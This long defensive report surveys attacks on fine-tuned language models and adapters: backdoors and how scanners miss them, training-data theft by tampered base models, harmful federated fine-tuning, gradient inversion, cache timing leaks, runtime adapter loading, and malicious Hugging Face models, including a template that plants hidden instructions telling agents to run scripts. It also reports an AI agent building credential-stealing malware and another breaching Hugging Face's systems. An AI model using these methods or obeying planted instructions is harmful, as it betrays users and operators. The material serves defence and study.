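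The attacker also has to separate real questions from invented ones, and can treat a reply that keeps recurring as more likely to be genuine. To measure how close a reply comes to a real question, Zhang and colleagues use

**match = 2·p / (q + s)**

where p is the length of the opening that the two share, q is the length of the real question and s is the length of the reply. A perfect copy scores 100%. The table shows how the average score changed with choices the customer might make.

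| Customer's choice | Model | Average match, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 29.8% → 30.6% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% → 40.0% |
| Adding 1,000 examples of refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% → 39.8% |
| Differential privacy | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% → at most 1.3% |
| Training on the answers only | Qwen2.5 7B | 29.8% → 5.2% |

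LoRA gave almost no protection. Studies of ordinary models found that LoRA-tuned ones rarely repeat their training data, but those models had not been taught to repeat it. Longer tuning made the theft easier because the model memorised the questions better. Adding refusals to the tuning data made the Llama model refuse more of the attacker's requests, but the attacker could ask again and discard the refusals.

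Differential privacy stopped the theft, but the customer's model then solved only between 1.2% and 4.6% of a set of mathematics problems, depending on the strength of the protection, compared with 14% without it. Differential privacy also required about one and a half times as much memory and training time. Because the model solved so few problems even without the protection, these results are a poor basis for estimating the loss of accuracy on other tasks.

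The most practical defence was to train on the answers alone, though customers may have to change a default setting in their training software to do this. It brought the average match below 13.4%, the score of an untampered model whose tuning included the questions.

### What a downstream user can check

A simple test for this kind of theft is to tune the base model on harmless data and ask it to repeat its training questions. When Zhang and colleagues used a request similar in meaning to the attacker's but worded differently, the tampered model repeated 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% for an untampered one. But when the attacker's secret request was a string of nonsense, the same test recovered only 6.2%. A clearly high result is therefore a reason to reject the base model, but a low one doesn't rule out tampering.

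Scanners that look for backdoors in general have similar blind spots. Wen and colleagues tested three methods on their length trigger:

- **BAIT** searches for an output that the model is suspiciously ready to produce. It did not flag any of the backdoored models.
- **ONION** deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting it reduced attack success from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions made some inputs too short to fire the trigger.
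- **STRIP** adds other text to the input, in this case about 60 tokens. The trigger fired at 90, so the method worked on inputs of 65 to 70 tokens but barely at all on inputs of 25 to 34.

A user who suspects a length trigger can test for it by sending similar requests of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour.

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use adapters to look for the hidden response and not the trigger. They train a small adapter to push the model towards each possible answer in turn. If a backdoor already leads to one of those answers, the adapter should need only a small change that points in much the same direction as the existing weights. For each answer c, they compute

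**score(c) = z(alignment) − z(size)**

- **size** is the size of the adapter's change relative to the original weights.
- **alignment** is the cosine similarity between the change and the original weights.
- **z** measures how far a value is from the median for all the answers.

The method scores each answer twice, first using a small set of clean examples and then using artificial examples generated from the model. In each ranking, the answer with the highest score is the most likely target. On 89 backdoored image classifiers, the two rankings agreed on the top answer 70% of the time, and that answer was the target in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, a shortlist of about two answers contained the target 63% of the time.

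These figures measure how well the method finds the target in a model that has a backdoor, which is easier than deciding whether a model has one. The method also depends on a fixed list of possible answers. An image classifier may have ten or a hundred, but a language model can write any text. The method might still help a user with a specific suspicion, such as that a base model secretly favours one company's products, but someone would have to test this on language models.

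A user can also compare a suspect model's weights with an earlier version. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that finds the main directions in which the weights have changed and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless website tasks. Its baseline for normal activity came from data that didn't match the agent's work closely enough. Even a better detector would need a trustworthy earlier version of the model, which may not exist if the original developer is the attacker.

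If the user can't rule out a backdoor in the base model, they can check requests as they arrive. A detector called BadActs, which examines a model's internal signals, caught 99% of triggered inputs to a P-Trojan model and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if one request in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 99 in 100 warnings would be false alarms.

Filters on an agent's actions can fail because the harmful step looks like normal work. Boisvert and colleagues tested two such filters on a web agent that had learned a backdoor from malicious instructions planted on web pages. The backdoor worked 92% of the time without a filter, 85% with one filter and 93% with the other.

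Zhao and colleagues had better results with text classifiers. They train a second copy of the suspect model on examples with randomly assigned labels, which makes it unsure about ordinary inputs. The copy stays confident on inputs that contain the trigger, because the random labels don't break the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. The system then rejects any input on which the copy is too confident.

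On LoRA-tuned LLaMA, this cut attack success from 100% to zero for the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers when the attacker had used other reviews. With the sentence-structure trigger, attacks still succeeded 29% of the time, or 55% if the attacker had the customer's dataset. Accuracy on clean reviews usually fell by one or two percentage points, but by about five in that last case. The method suits a company that uses a base model to sort messages into a few categories, but not one that runs a chat assistant, which has no fixed set of labels to randomise.

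## What can a training partner, a host or another tenant take?

A base developer has to act before anyone else's tuning begins, while people who share the training process or the server have access as it runs. They see adapter updates, internal signals or response times that the finished model's answers don't contain. A training partner can also change the result.

### How several organisations train one adapter

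Suppose 15 hospitals want one medical adapter but can't pool their patient records. In federated fine-tuning, each hospital keeps its records and holds a copy of the same frozen base model. A coordinating server sends out the current adapter. Each hospital trains it for a few steps on its own data and returns only the change. The server then combines the changes and starts the next round, usually with the rule

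**θ(new) = θ(old) + Σₖ (mₖ / M)·Δθₖ**

- **θ** stands for the adapter's weights.
- **Δθₖ** is the change that participant k returns.
- **mₖ** is the number of examples participant k trained on, and **M** is the total for all participants.

If all 15 hospitals have the same amount of data, each controls a fifteenth of every update.

### A participant who trains on harmful examples

Because the records never leave the hospitals, the server can't screen anyone's training data. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested what a dishonest participant could do. In a simulation with 15 participants, the malicious ones followed the protocol but trained on harmful questions and answers, while the others trained on medical or mathematics questions.

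Before training, the four base models gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. With malicious participants, the rate passed 70% by the twentieth round in most LoRA runs. With two methods that train far fewer weights, the rate usually ended between 40% and 60%, but only LoRA reliably made the models better at medicine.

The models date from 2023 and 2024. *Refusal Localizes* later found that a few harmful examples can be enough when the attacker controls all of the training. Honest participants dilute a harmful update but probably don't counteract it, since medical questions don't train a model to refuse. When the malicious participants left after a few rounds, further honest training hardly changed the attack success rate.

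A server can try to discard or outvote suspicious updates. The table shows attack success on one small model when 3 of the 15 participants were malicious.

| How the server combines updates | Honest participants all train on medicine | All on mathematics | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
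| DnC, which removes outliers | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering, which groups similar updates | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

Li and colleagues blame the failures on differences between honest participants, which make a harmful update harder to pick out. This fits the last column. But DnC also failed when every honest participant trained on mathematics, and it left the model less safe than plain averaging did, so similar data doesn't guarantee that DnC will work.

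Retraining the model afterwards to refuse harmful requests was more dependable. Four final rounds of training on examples of safe conversation brought the attack success rate below 10%, but they also reduced one Llama model's accuracy by up to 3% on medical questions and 20% on mathematics.

### What a coordinator can reconstruct from updates

A dishonest coordinator can try to work out participants' private examples from the changes they return, an attack known as gradient inversion. It is possible because a gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight, depends on the layer's input. If a neuron computes v = w·y + b, and only one input y activates it, then

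**(∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b) = y**

where L is the error. Dividing one gradient by the other gives the input exactly. In ordinary training, many inputs activate each neuron and their contributions blend together. The coordinator can prevent this by preparing the model so that different inputs activate different neurons.

*Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a coordinator could recover a participant's training images from the updates it sent while training adapter layers inserted in an image classifier. The coordinator tampered with the base model before training and with the adapters during it. From one participant's update on 32 small images, the coordinator recovered 110 of the 128 patches that made up the images. A smaller adapter only slowed the attack. With eight neurons per adapter, one round revealed a single patch of an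 example image, and five rounds revealed all of it.

That method doesn't carry over to LoRA, whose matrices normally lack the activation step that keeps inputs apart. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) separates the inputs another way and recovers text from LoRA updates. In this attack, the coordinator also tampers with both the base model and the adapter. The altered base carries each token's signal through the network almost unchanged, and the altered adapter makes each column of B's gradient reveal the token at one position. A rank-4 adapter can therefore reveal four tokens per layer, so four layers are enough for a 16-token sentence.

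On RoBERTa-base, the attack recovered 16-token texts from five datasets almost perfectly. When the participant trained on 64 texts at once, the attack still recovered between 42% and 52% of the tokens. DAGER, an earlier attack, needs no tampering, but it works on LoRA only if the whole batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which for a rank-16 adapter means one short sentence.

MineGrad's coordinator has to tamper with the base weights, so a participant who compared them with a published hash would notice the change before sending anything. This check is impossible if the coordinator is the only source of the base model. The coordinator makes no attempt to keep the model useful, so poor training results could also reveal the tampering, but only after the theft, which takes just one round.

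Some federated systems use secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see only the sum of all updates. The coordinator can bypass this by sending tampered adapters to its victims and all-zero adapters to everyone else. The other participants' updates are then zero, so the sum contains only the victims' updates. With 100 participants, the attack still recovered every token of 16-token texts and 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. Participants could detect the attack by comparing the adapters they receive.

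Sami and colleagues found that adding noise to the gradients did little to stop the attack at the levels they tried, and so did deleting the smallest 99% of values. Limiting the gradients' size stopped it, though they didn't test an attack designed to get around the limit. Differential privacy combines such a limit with noise, so it might still work even though noise alone didn't.

### Copying an adapter during secure training

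Two parties can also train together under cryptographic protocols meant to hide the examples from the adapter's owner and the adapter from the data owner. *VeilTune* reports attacks on three of these protocols: SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning. All three hide the adapter's weights but show the data owner some values computed with them. SAP reveals the model's internal signals, and the other two reveal its output scores.

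The data owner can train a second adapter until it produces the same values as the real one. This resembles copying a model through ordinary queries, but the internal signals contain far more information than a service's answers. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the real adapter on test inputs after the data owner observed one training step.

| Task | Model trained only on the data owner's examples | Copy from SAP | Copy from PrivTuner | Copy from SecP-Tuning |
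|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88–91% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 94.3% |
| Business reviews | 90–92% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 94.7% |
| News topics | 90% | 98.6% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| Whether one text implies another | 72% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 82.9% |

On the first three tasks, every copy agreed at least 93.9% of the time. Only a small part of that agreement is due to the attack, because the data owner could reach about 90% without one. On the last task, which is harder, the copies improved on the data owner's own model by 11 to 21 points.

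The PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning figures also depend on the data owner adding 512 public sentences to the training batch as extra queries. Without those sentences, the copies did worse on the last task than the data owner's own model. All the tests used RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, so they don't show how well the attack would copy an adapter for a chat model.

The attack doesn't contradict the protocols' security proofs. Such a proof first lists what each party may learn, then shows that the party could have produced everything it sees from that information alone:

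**what the party sees ≈ S(the party's own inputs, what the protocol lets it learn)**

Here S is a procedure with no access to the other party's secrets, and ≈ means that nobody can feasibly tell the two sides apart. The three protocols allow the internal signals or output scores to be revealed. Their proofs rule out any leak beyond those values, but don't limit what someone can work out from them.

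*VeilTune*'s own protocol lets a training partner take less. It splits every value that depends on the adapter into random-looking shares, runs the whole training step on the shares, and reveals only the finished adapter, to its owner. Its proof has a similar limit, because the owner may still search the finished adapter for traces of the training examples. The proof also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that an outside supplier of random numbers doesn't help either of them cheat.

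Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Communication is the larger drawback. Training on 32 short film reviews required each party to exchange 3.9 TB, which took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and would take about 28 hours over a slower long-distance connection.

### What a host can infer from activations

An ordinary host does not need such attacks, since it holds the adapter file and can read every prompt. *Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that keeps the adapter from the host. The host runs the large base layers and the customer runs the adapter on their own machine. For each base layer, the customer sends the input x, receives W0·x and adds the adapter's contribution.

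These inputs and outputs are called activations, and the host may be able to infer the adapter from them. If it also sees the layer's full output h, for example in what the customer sends to a later layer, it can compute

**h − W0·x = (α/r)·B·A·x**

One subtraction gives the adapter's effect on one input. A host that collected as many independent inputs as there are numbers in x, often 4,096, could solve for the whole product B·A. A few long documents might provide that many inputs. Gupta and colleagues point out the risk but didn't carry out the attack, and the steps between layers may make the attack harder than it looks from the equation.

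Their defence is for the customer to add noise n to each input and remove its effect afterwards:

**W0·(x + n) − W0·n = W0·x**

The noise cancels exactly, so the model's answers don't change. The slowdown was small compared with the delay from sending data over a network. But the host calculates W0·n in advance, so it sees the noise. Gupta and colleagues suggest preparing several noise values and varying them between layers so the host can't tell which one the customer used.

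This protection is probably weaker than it sounds. If two inputs carry the same noise, subtracting one from the other removes it, and the adapter's effect on the difference reveals as much as its effect on a clean input. Fresh noise for every input would prevent this, but the customer would have to calculate W0·n privately each time. That takes as much work as running the layer, which is what the customer is paying the host to do.

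### What another tenant can learn from cache timing

Tenants, the customers who share a server, can't see activations, but they can time the server's responses. As a model processes a prompt, the server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. If a later prompt opens with the same words, the server can reuse those results and start answering sooner. A tenant who guesses an opening and gets an unusually fast response learns that someone recently used those words, and can then extend the guess one token at a time.

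Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, list earlier attacks of this kind. Two of them had average success rates of 89% or more and needed roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. A 50-token prompt would take about 5,600 to 15,300 requests. Rate limits could make the attack too slow to finish before the server discards the cached results.

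Those attacks were on general-purpose servers. When many adapters share a base model, the cached results usually depend on the adapter that produced them, so a correctly built server reuses them only for requests to the same adapter. The people most at risk are probably those who share an adapter with the attacker, such as patients who consult the same medical assistant.

Giving each user a separate cache removes the timing signal between users. In Chu and colleagues' tests, separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% on a Llama model with 13 billion weights and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion. Delaying fast responses would also hide the signal but lose most of the benefit of caching.

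Chu and colleagues propose a compromise called SafeKV, which keeps every cached passage private until a series of filters finds nothing sensitive in it, then lets other users' requests reuse it. SafeKV removed up to 41% of the extra delay that separate caches caused. On average, attackers failed to detect sensitive passages in just over 94% of tests. The filters mainly look for personal information, so SafeKV might share a confidential business plan that contains none.

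SafeKV also checks for suspicious reuse, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a rise or a fall in the number of users per cache hit is the warning sign. For medical or legal prompts, separate caches look worth the delay.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator can't read. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, put a base model and a private adapter inside one. The processor signs a statement identifying the software that is running, and the adapter's owner and the client each check it. The owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client sends prompts, only after these checks pass. When an automatic update changed three startup entries, the check failed and the owner's key stayed secret. Routine maintenance can therefore interrupt the service.

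On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the checks and encrypted connections added about 0.26 seconds to an average request of 11 seconds. The baseline was a run without them inside the same protected machine, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the memory protection itself.

The same model produced about 2 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and 72 on an Nvidia H20 graphics card in its own protected mode. The graphics card test measured only generation speed, without the two-sided checks. Li and colleagues consider the slower version suitable for work that can wait, such as drafting meeting minutes.

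Running one adapter per protected machine gives up the savings from sharing a base model among many customers. The operator may still learn something from timing, memory access patterns and network traffic, and a client can still try to copy the adapter by querying it. The client also has to trust the adapter's owner, because the checks confirm only which adapter is running, so an approved adapter with a backdoor would pass.

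## Which tiers are open in real deployments, and what closes them?

The attackers an organisation has to plan for depend largely on how it obtains and runs its model. The table shows who normally holds each kind of access in five common arrangements.

| Deployment | Query access | Fine-tuning access | Distribution access | Base-model control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model without tuning | Every customer | The provider | The provider | The provider |
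| Commercial tuning service | Every customer, and the users of products they build | Customers the provider accepts | Each customer, over the users of its own product | The provider |
| Server that loads many adapters | Every tenant | Whoever trains the adapters | Anyone who can add or replace an adapter on the server | The base developer and the server's operator |
| Model downloaded from a hub | Whoever the downloader lets in | Anyone who downloads the weights | Any account that publishes adapters for that base | The base developer, and anyone who uploads an altered copy |
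| Adapter on a phone or laptop | The device's user | Anyone who can extract the weights | The app's developer, and anyone who repackages the app | The device maker or the app's developer |

Query access is open in every row. The rows differ most in the two middle columns. A company that uses a hosted model without tuning depends on one supplier to keep everything secure, while one that downloads a model chooses among files from thousands of accounts and has to check them itself.

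### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI, whose tuning service was the target of several of the 2023 attacks, is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

- On May 7, 2026, organisations that had never used the service lost the ability to start tuning jobs.
- On July 2, 2026, so did organisations that had not sent a request to a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose it as well.

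Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that month will have the tuned model for less than two weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. An attacker who has already trained away a model's refusals can also keep using it until its base model is retired. In the meantime, a stolen account with a recent tuning history is more useful to an attacker than a new account, which can't tune anything.

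Other large providers still sell tuning. Google Cloud lets customers tune its Gemini models on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning. In the first method, described in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads the examples and chooses the adapter size, the number of passes over the data and a multiplier for the learning rate. The finished model runs on Google's servers. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Zhan and colleagues used 340 to remove GPT-4's refusals, so a harmful job wouldn't stand out by its size.

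In reinforcement learning, the customer supplies prompts and up to 16 functions that score the model's attempts, and can write some of these functions as programs. A harmful aim could then be in a scoring program, and the data might contain no harmful answers for a screening tool to find. A provider would have to inspect both the data and the scoring programs.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers tune Amazon's own Nova and Titan models and Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. Microsoft sells tuning of some OpenAI models through its cloud. In February, it announced in a company blog post that it was extending tuning of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, but only for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In April, it made reinforcement tuning of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, available from at least 13 regions (Microsoft,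 2026). Both announcements came before OpenAI's first cut-off in May, so customers should check that the offers still stand.

Attackers who want harmful answers for their own use lose little from OpenAI's decision. They can tune a downloaded model, with no provider to screen the data, and pay someone else to run it. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* describes a service that hosts models customers have tuned elsewhere, with up to 200 GB of weights for a text model. The service accepts versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight models. The host of an imported model never sees the training, so it can't screen the data or constrain the update, but it can test the finished weights and filter the outputs.

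The change may increase the risk for honest customers. A firm that tuned GPT-4.1 relied on OpenAI for the base model, the training and the servers. If it moves to an open model with a public adapter, it has to trust the base model's developer and a stranger's adapter, and it may have to secure a server too. It can avoid some of this by paying for managed tuning of an open model, though it would still depend on the base model's developer. Microsoft charges for this tuning by the token, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several models from its Gemma 4 family.

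### Loading adapters into a running server

An operator can load adapters when the server starts or while it runs. Anyone who can load them at runtime has distribution access without persuading somebody to download a file.

OWASP, a non-profit that sets out common software weaknesses, covers the risk in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of its list of language-model risks. It warns that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model through merging, or through serving software that downloads adapters and applies them to a deployed model. In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter before the customer receives it. OWASP cites no actual case of this.

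vLLM keeps runtime loading off by default, and an operator has to change two settings to enable it. vLLM's *Security* states that it is "not a secure operation" and that only trusted administrators should be able to reach it. The recommended protection is a reverse proxy, a program that stands in front of the server and passes on only approved kinds of request.

An access key alone doesn't stop attackers from changing a model served with vLLM. The server requires the same key for loading adapters and for ordinary chat requests, so an operator who gives it to customers may also be letting them load adapters. Other functions on the server don't require the key, including one that answers prompts and one that updates the model's weights. An attacker who can reach the weight-update function can change the model without loading an adapter.

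An attack through runtime loading can leave little for a later inspection to find. Red Hat's engineers loaded the backdoored email adapter into a running vLLM server, used it and unloaded it. The server then listed only the clean base model, and according to Red Hat, the requests leave only an ordinary success message in the log.

Loading an adapter under a new name affects only the requests that use that name. In Red Hat's sequence, the attacker loads the adapter and sends the request that triggers it. To affect other users, the attacker would have to replace an adapter those users already use and keep its name. Operators should therefore watch for changes to the weights behind existing names as well as for new names on the adapter list.

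A server can also find and load adapters by itself. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes add-ons that do this when a request names an adapter the server hasn't loaded. The add-on looks in a local folder or a list of Hugging Face repositories, and any adapter it loads stays available for later requests. Before loading from a folder, it checks that the configuration is valid and names the right base model, but a backdoored adapter would pass because the check only tests compatibility. Anyone who can write to the folder, or who controls one of the listed repositories, can decide what the server loads next. vLLM calls remote downloads insecure and advises against them in production.

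Nobody seems to have counted how many servers have runtime loading switched on. Red Hat claims that the setting often reaches production when someone copies a configuration from a test system, but gives no figures. AIBrix, a system that manages vLLM servers, requires the setting for its adapter feature, according to its documentation page *Lora Dynamic Loading*. NVIDIA's documentation describes Dynamo, another serving system, as supporting runtime loading from a disk, Amazon's storage service or Hugging Face.

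The advice to load every adapter at start-up suits an operator with a few that rarely change, but it is harder to follow with thousands. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 62 research systems built to serve many variants of one model. Among the 47 that gave a number, the main experiment used a median of 20 adapters, while ten systems reported a test with 1,000 or more. Kliukovkin found no public log of real language-model requests that identifies the adapter behind each one, so the typical number in commercial use is unknown. An operator who needs runtime loading can restrict it to a separate administrative network and have a program check each file's hash against an approved list before loading it.

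### Attacks on real users

The attacks that security researchers have caught on Hugging Face used malicious programs or altered chat templates. None of them depended on behaviour trained into the weights.

In the largest search, Düzgün at Malspark scanned 3,273,389 public repositories on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious models. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads, not users, so fewer people may have been affected. All five models were in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Every GGUF model carries its chat template inside the file.

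Three of the models came from one account. Their template added a hidden instruction to the conversation for any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. The other two came from a second account and had a Windows remote-access program attached after the weights, where loading software doesn't read. Their template made the model begin its answers with a command that would start the program if the user ran it.

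ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads for the two models with the hidden program. The attacker changed the models' templates only on November 26, so people who downloaded the files before then got the program without the instruction to start it. A user who had pinned the earlier version would have avoided the new template but still had malware on their disk.

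Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But one of the files, which KIberblick identified by its hash, was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models. Its page there showed 173 downloads. Removing a model from one site doesn't remove the copies on other sites or on users' computers.

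ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog, a software security company, found a different method the same week. On November 24, a new account published what looked like a tuned Llama model but was a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The program ran if the user allowed the repository's code to run during loading. An AI agent had built the program, which stole and published the agent's own keys when the agent tested it.

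Five hours later the same account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Some attackers don't supply a working model. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reported in October on many fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular contained no neural network. Anyone who asked it a question would have noticed, but the mining program could already have been running by then.

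Two other events in 2026 revealed weaknesses, but no known attack on users through model files. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that researchers at the security company Zafran found in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading image-generation models. The library was supposed to block a repository's own code unless the user allowed it. In one flaw, it checked the configuration with one request and loaded the files with another about 0.3 seconds later, so an attacker who changed the repository in between could get code past the check. Choosing a specific version of the repository in advance should have prevented this, but not another flaw, in which the malicious file could be in the repository from the start. Hugging Face released a corrected library on May 1.

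In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. An intruder who could alter public files there would have distribution access to everyone who downloaded them, without needing to attract users to a new account. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

A news search in December 2026 found no confirmed cases of malicious adapter weights in use, only malicious code, altered templates and research on the risk. The nearest case in OWASP's entry is PoisonGPT, a model whose makers edited its weights to spread misinformation, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. OWASP calls this an actual attack, but the makers published how they did it, so it was closer to a demonstration.

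Backdoored adapters could still be in use, since these scans can't find them. But criminals may have little reason to use them yet, because a hidden program can take over a computer directly, while a backdoored adapter can do only what the model's owner lets the model do. Backdoored adapters become more useful to criminals as more people give models access to email, files and command lines.

### Phones and laptops

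People who run models on a laptop download the same files as companies do, usually without anyone to check them. On phones, however, the app developer or phone maker normally chooses the model and the adapter, and the user may not know that either exists.

OWASP describes an attacker who takes a phone app apart, replaces its model and persuades people to install the altered version. It cites a real attack of this kind that affected 116 apps on Google Play, including banknote-recognition and parental-control apps. Those apps used predictive models rather than language models, but the method doesn't depend on what the model produces.

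OWASP recommends encrypting models on the device, checking that nobody has changed them, and using attestation, in which the device proves to the vendor which software it is running. Encryption makes an adapter harder to copy, but the device has to decrypt it before use, so a determined owner can probably still extract it. If the developer ships a bad adapter in an official update, it would pass all the checks on the device and could reach every user of the app.

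### A bank as an example

Suppose a bank downloads an open base model and adds a public adapter for financial language. It then trains a second adapter on its own customer-service records and opens the resulting assistant to customers. It runs everything on its own servers.

| Tier | Who holds it | What they might do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Customers, and anyone whose letters or web pages the assistant reads | Copy the assistant, look for private records, supply a trigger | Rate limits, separate caches, restricted tools |
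| Fine-tuning access | The bank's training team, and anyone who can add to its records | Weaken refusals by accident, or plant a backdoor | Limits on who can add data, tests after training |
| Distribution access | The public adapter's publisher, anyone who takes over that account, and anyone who can load adapters on the server | Plant a backdoor | Pinned hashes, restricted loading, tests of the whole system |
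| Base-model control | The base developer, and whoever uploaded the copy the bank used | Plant a backdoor, or prepare the base to repeat the bank's records | The developer's own copy, pinned hashes, training on answers only |

The base developer could also get query access, simply by opening an account at the bank.

The bank can start by pinning hashes, which means recording the fingerprint of each approved file and refusing to load anything that doesn't match. It should hash the configuration and the template as well as the weights. A GGUF model file includes the template, but models in the safetensors format usually keep it in a separate file, so a hash of the weights alone would miss a changed template. Red Hat also advises keeping approved adapters in a private store. If the server fetches them from Hugging Face each time it starts, a publisher can change the bank's assistant without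 the bank releasing anything. Pinning hashes doesn't protect the bank if it approves a file it should have rejected.

A digital signature adds evidence of where a file came from. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly those bytes. This check would expose a copy that someone altered in transit. It doesn't show that the model behaves well, and anyone who steals the private key can sign any file.

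The public adapter may also have no signature for the bank to check. OWASP notes that published models come with no strong assurance of origin, and that their description pages guarantee nothing. The bank can instead review the adapter and sign it, so that its servers accept only reviewed files. Red Hat suggests recording who trained each adapter, on which base and with what data. This record is useful evidence for the bank's own adapter, but for the public one it rests mostly on the publisher's word.

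A high download count is a poor substitute for a signature as a reason to trust an adapter. Kliukovkin counted 7,051 public adapters for seven base models and found that 1% of them received 30% of the downloads. The many users of those 70 or so adapters may notice an obvious fault, but they are unlikely to enter a rare trigger by chance. Attackers also have the most reason to take over the accounts that publish popular adapters.

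Restricted loading protects the computer from the files it loads. The bank should load its two adapters when the server starts, leave runtime loading off and never let a repository run its own code. If it must open files in the older pickle format, ThreatRoundup recommends version 2.6 or later of the machine-learning library PyTorch, whose default settings blocked the malicious pickle files in the JFrog case. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a GGUF file without hidden programs or harmful templates, but it leaves the weights unchanged. A backdoored adapter in the safetensors format would still load normally under all these rules.

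Isolation limits what an attacker can reach and what a compromised model can do. The bank's proxy should pass only chat requests to the model. Connections between machines in a larger vLLM system are insecure by default, so those machines need a private network. Red Hat's sample network rule limits who can connect to the model server but not where the server can connect, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from emailing data to an outsider. The program that carries out the assistant's tool calls needs its own limits, such as a list of permitted addresses.

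Customers also need to be isolated from one another because a shared cache allows timing attacks. vLLM's developers cite research in which prompt openings of eight tokens gave an almost perfect timing signal (AUC 0.99). vLLM doesn't separate customers' caches by default, but it can if the bank attaches a secret value, called a salt, to each customer's requests. Only requests with the same salt share cached results. The salt has to be random because anyone could guess an account number.

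An isolated assistant can still give dishonest answers. A backdoor that makes it recommend an unsuitable loan needs no outside connection, because the bank delivers the answer to the customer.

The bank has to test the system it will deploy, with both adapters, the final template, the same serving software and the same type of hardware. Approving each adapter separately isn't enough, because two adapters that are safe alone can be unsafe together. With two adapters there are only four versions to compare: the base alone, the base with either adapter, and the base with both. If a fault appears only when the public adapter is present, the bank can start its investigation with that adapter.

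The tests should include requests that should not trigger an email or any other action, and some requests that contain realistic but invented confidential data. The bank needs to write the tests itself, because OWASP warns that an attacker can tune a model to do well on published safety tests. The bank should rerun them after any change to the system.

Even a perfect result leaves room for failures. If n randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about

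**3 / n**

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 in a million customer requests. This limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test, not to an attacker's secret phrase that the testers never tried.

The comparison of the four versions may also show that the public adapter adds little once the bank has trained its own. If so, the bank could leave out the public adapter. Neither the publisher nor anyone who took over the publisher's account could then change the assistant, though the bank would still depend on the base developer.
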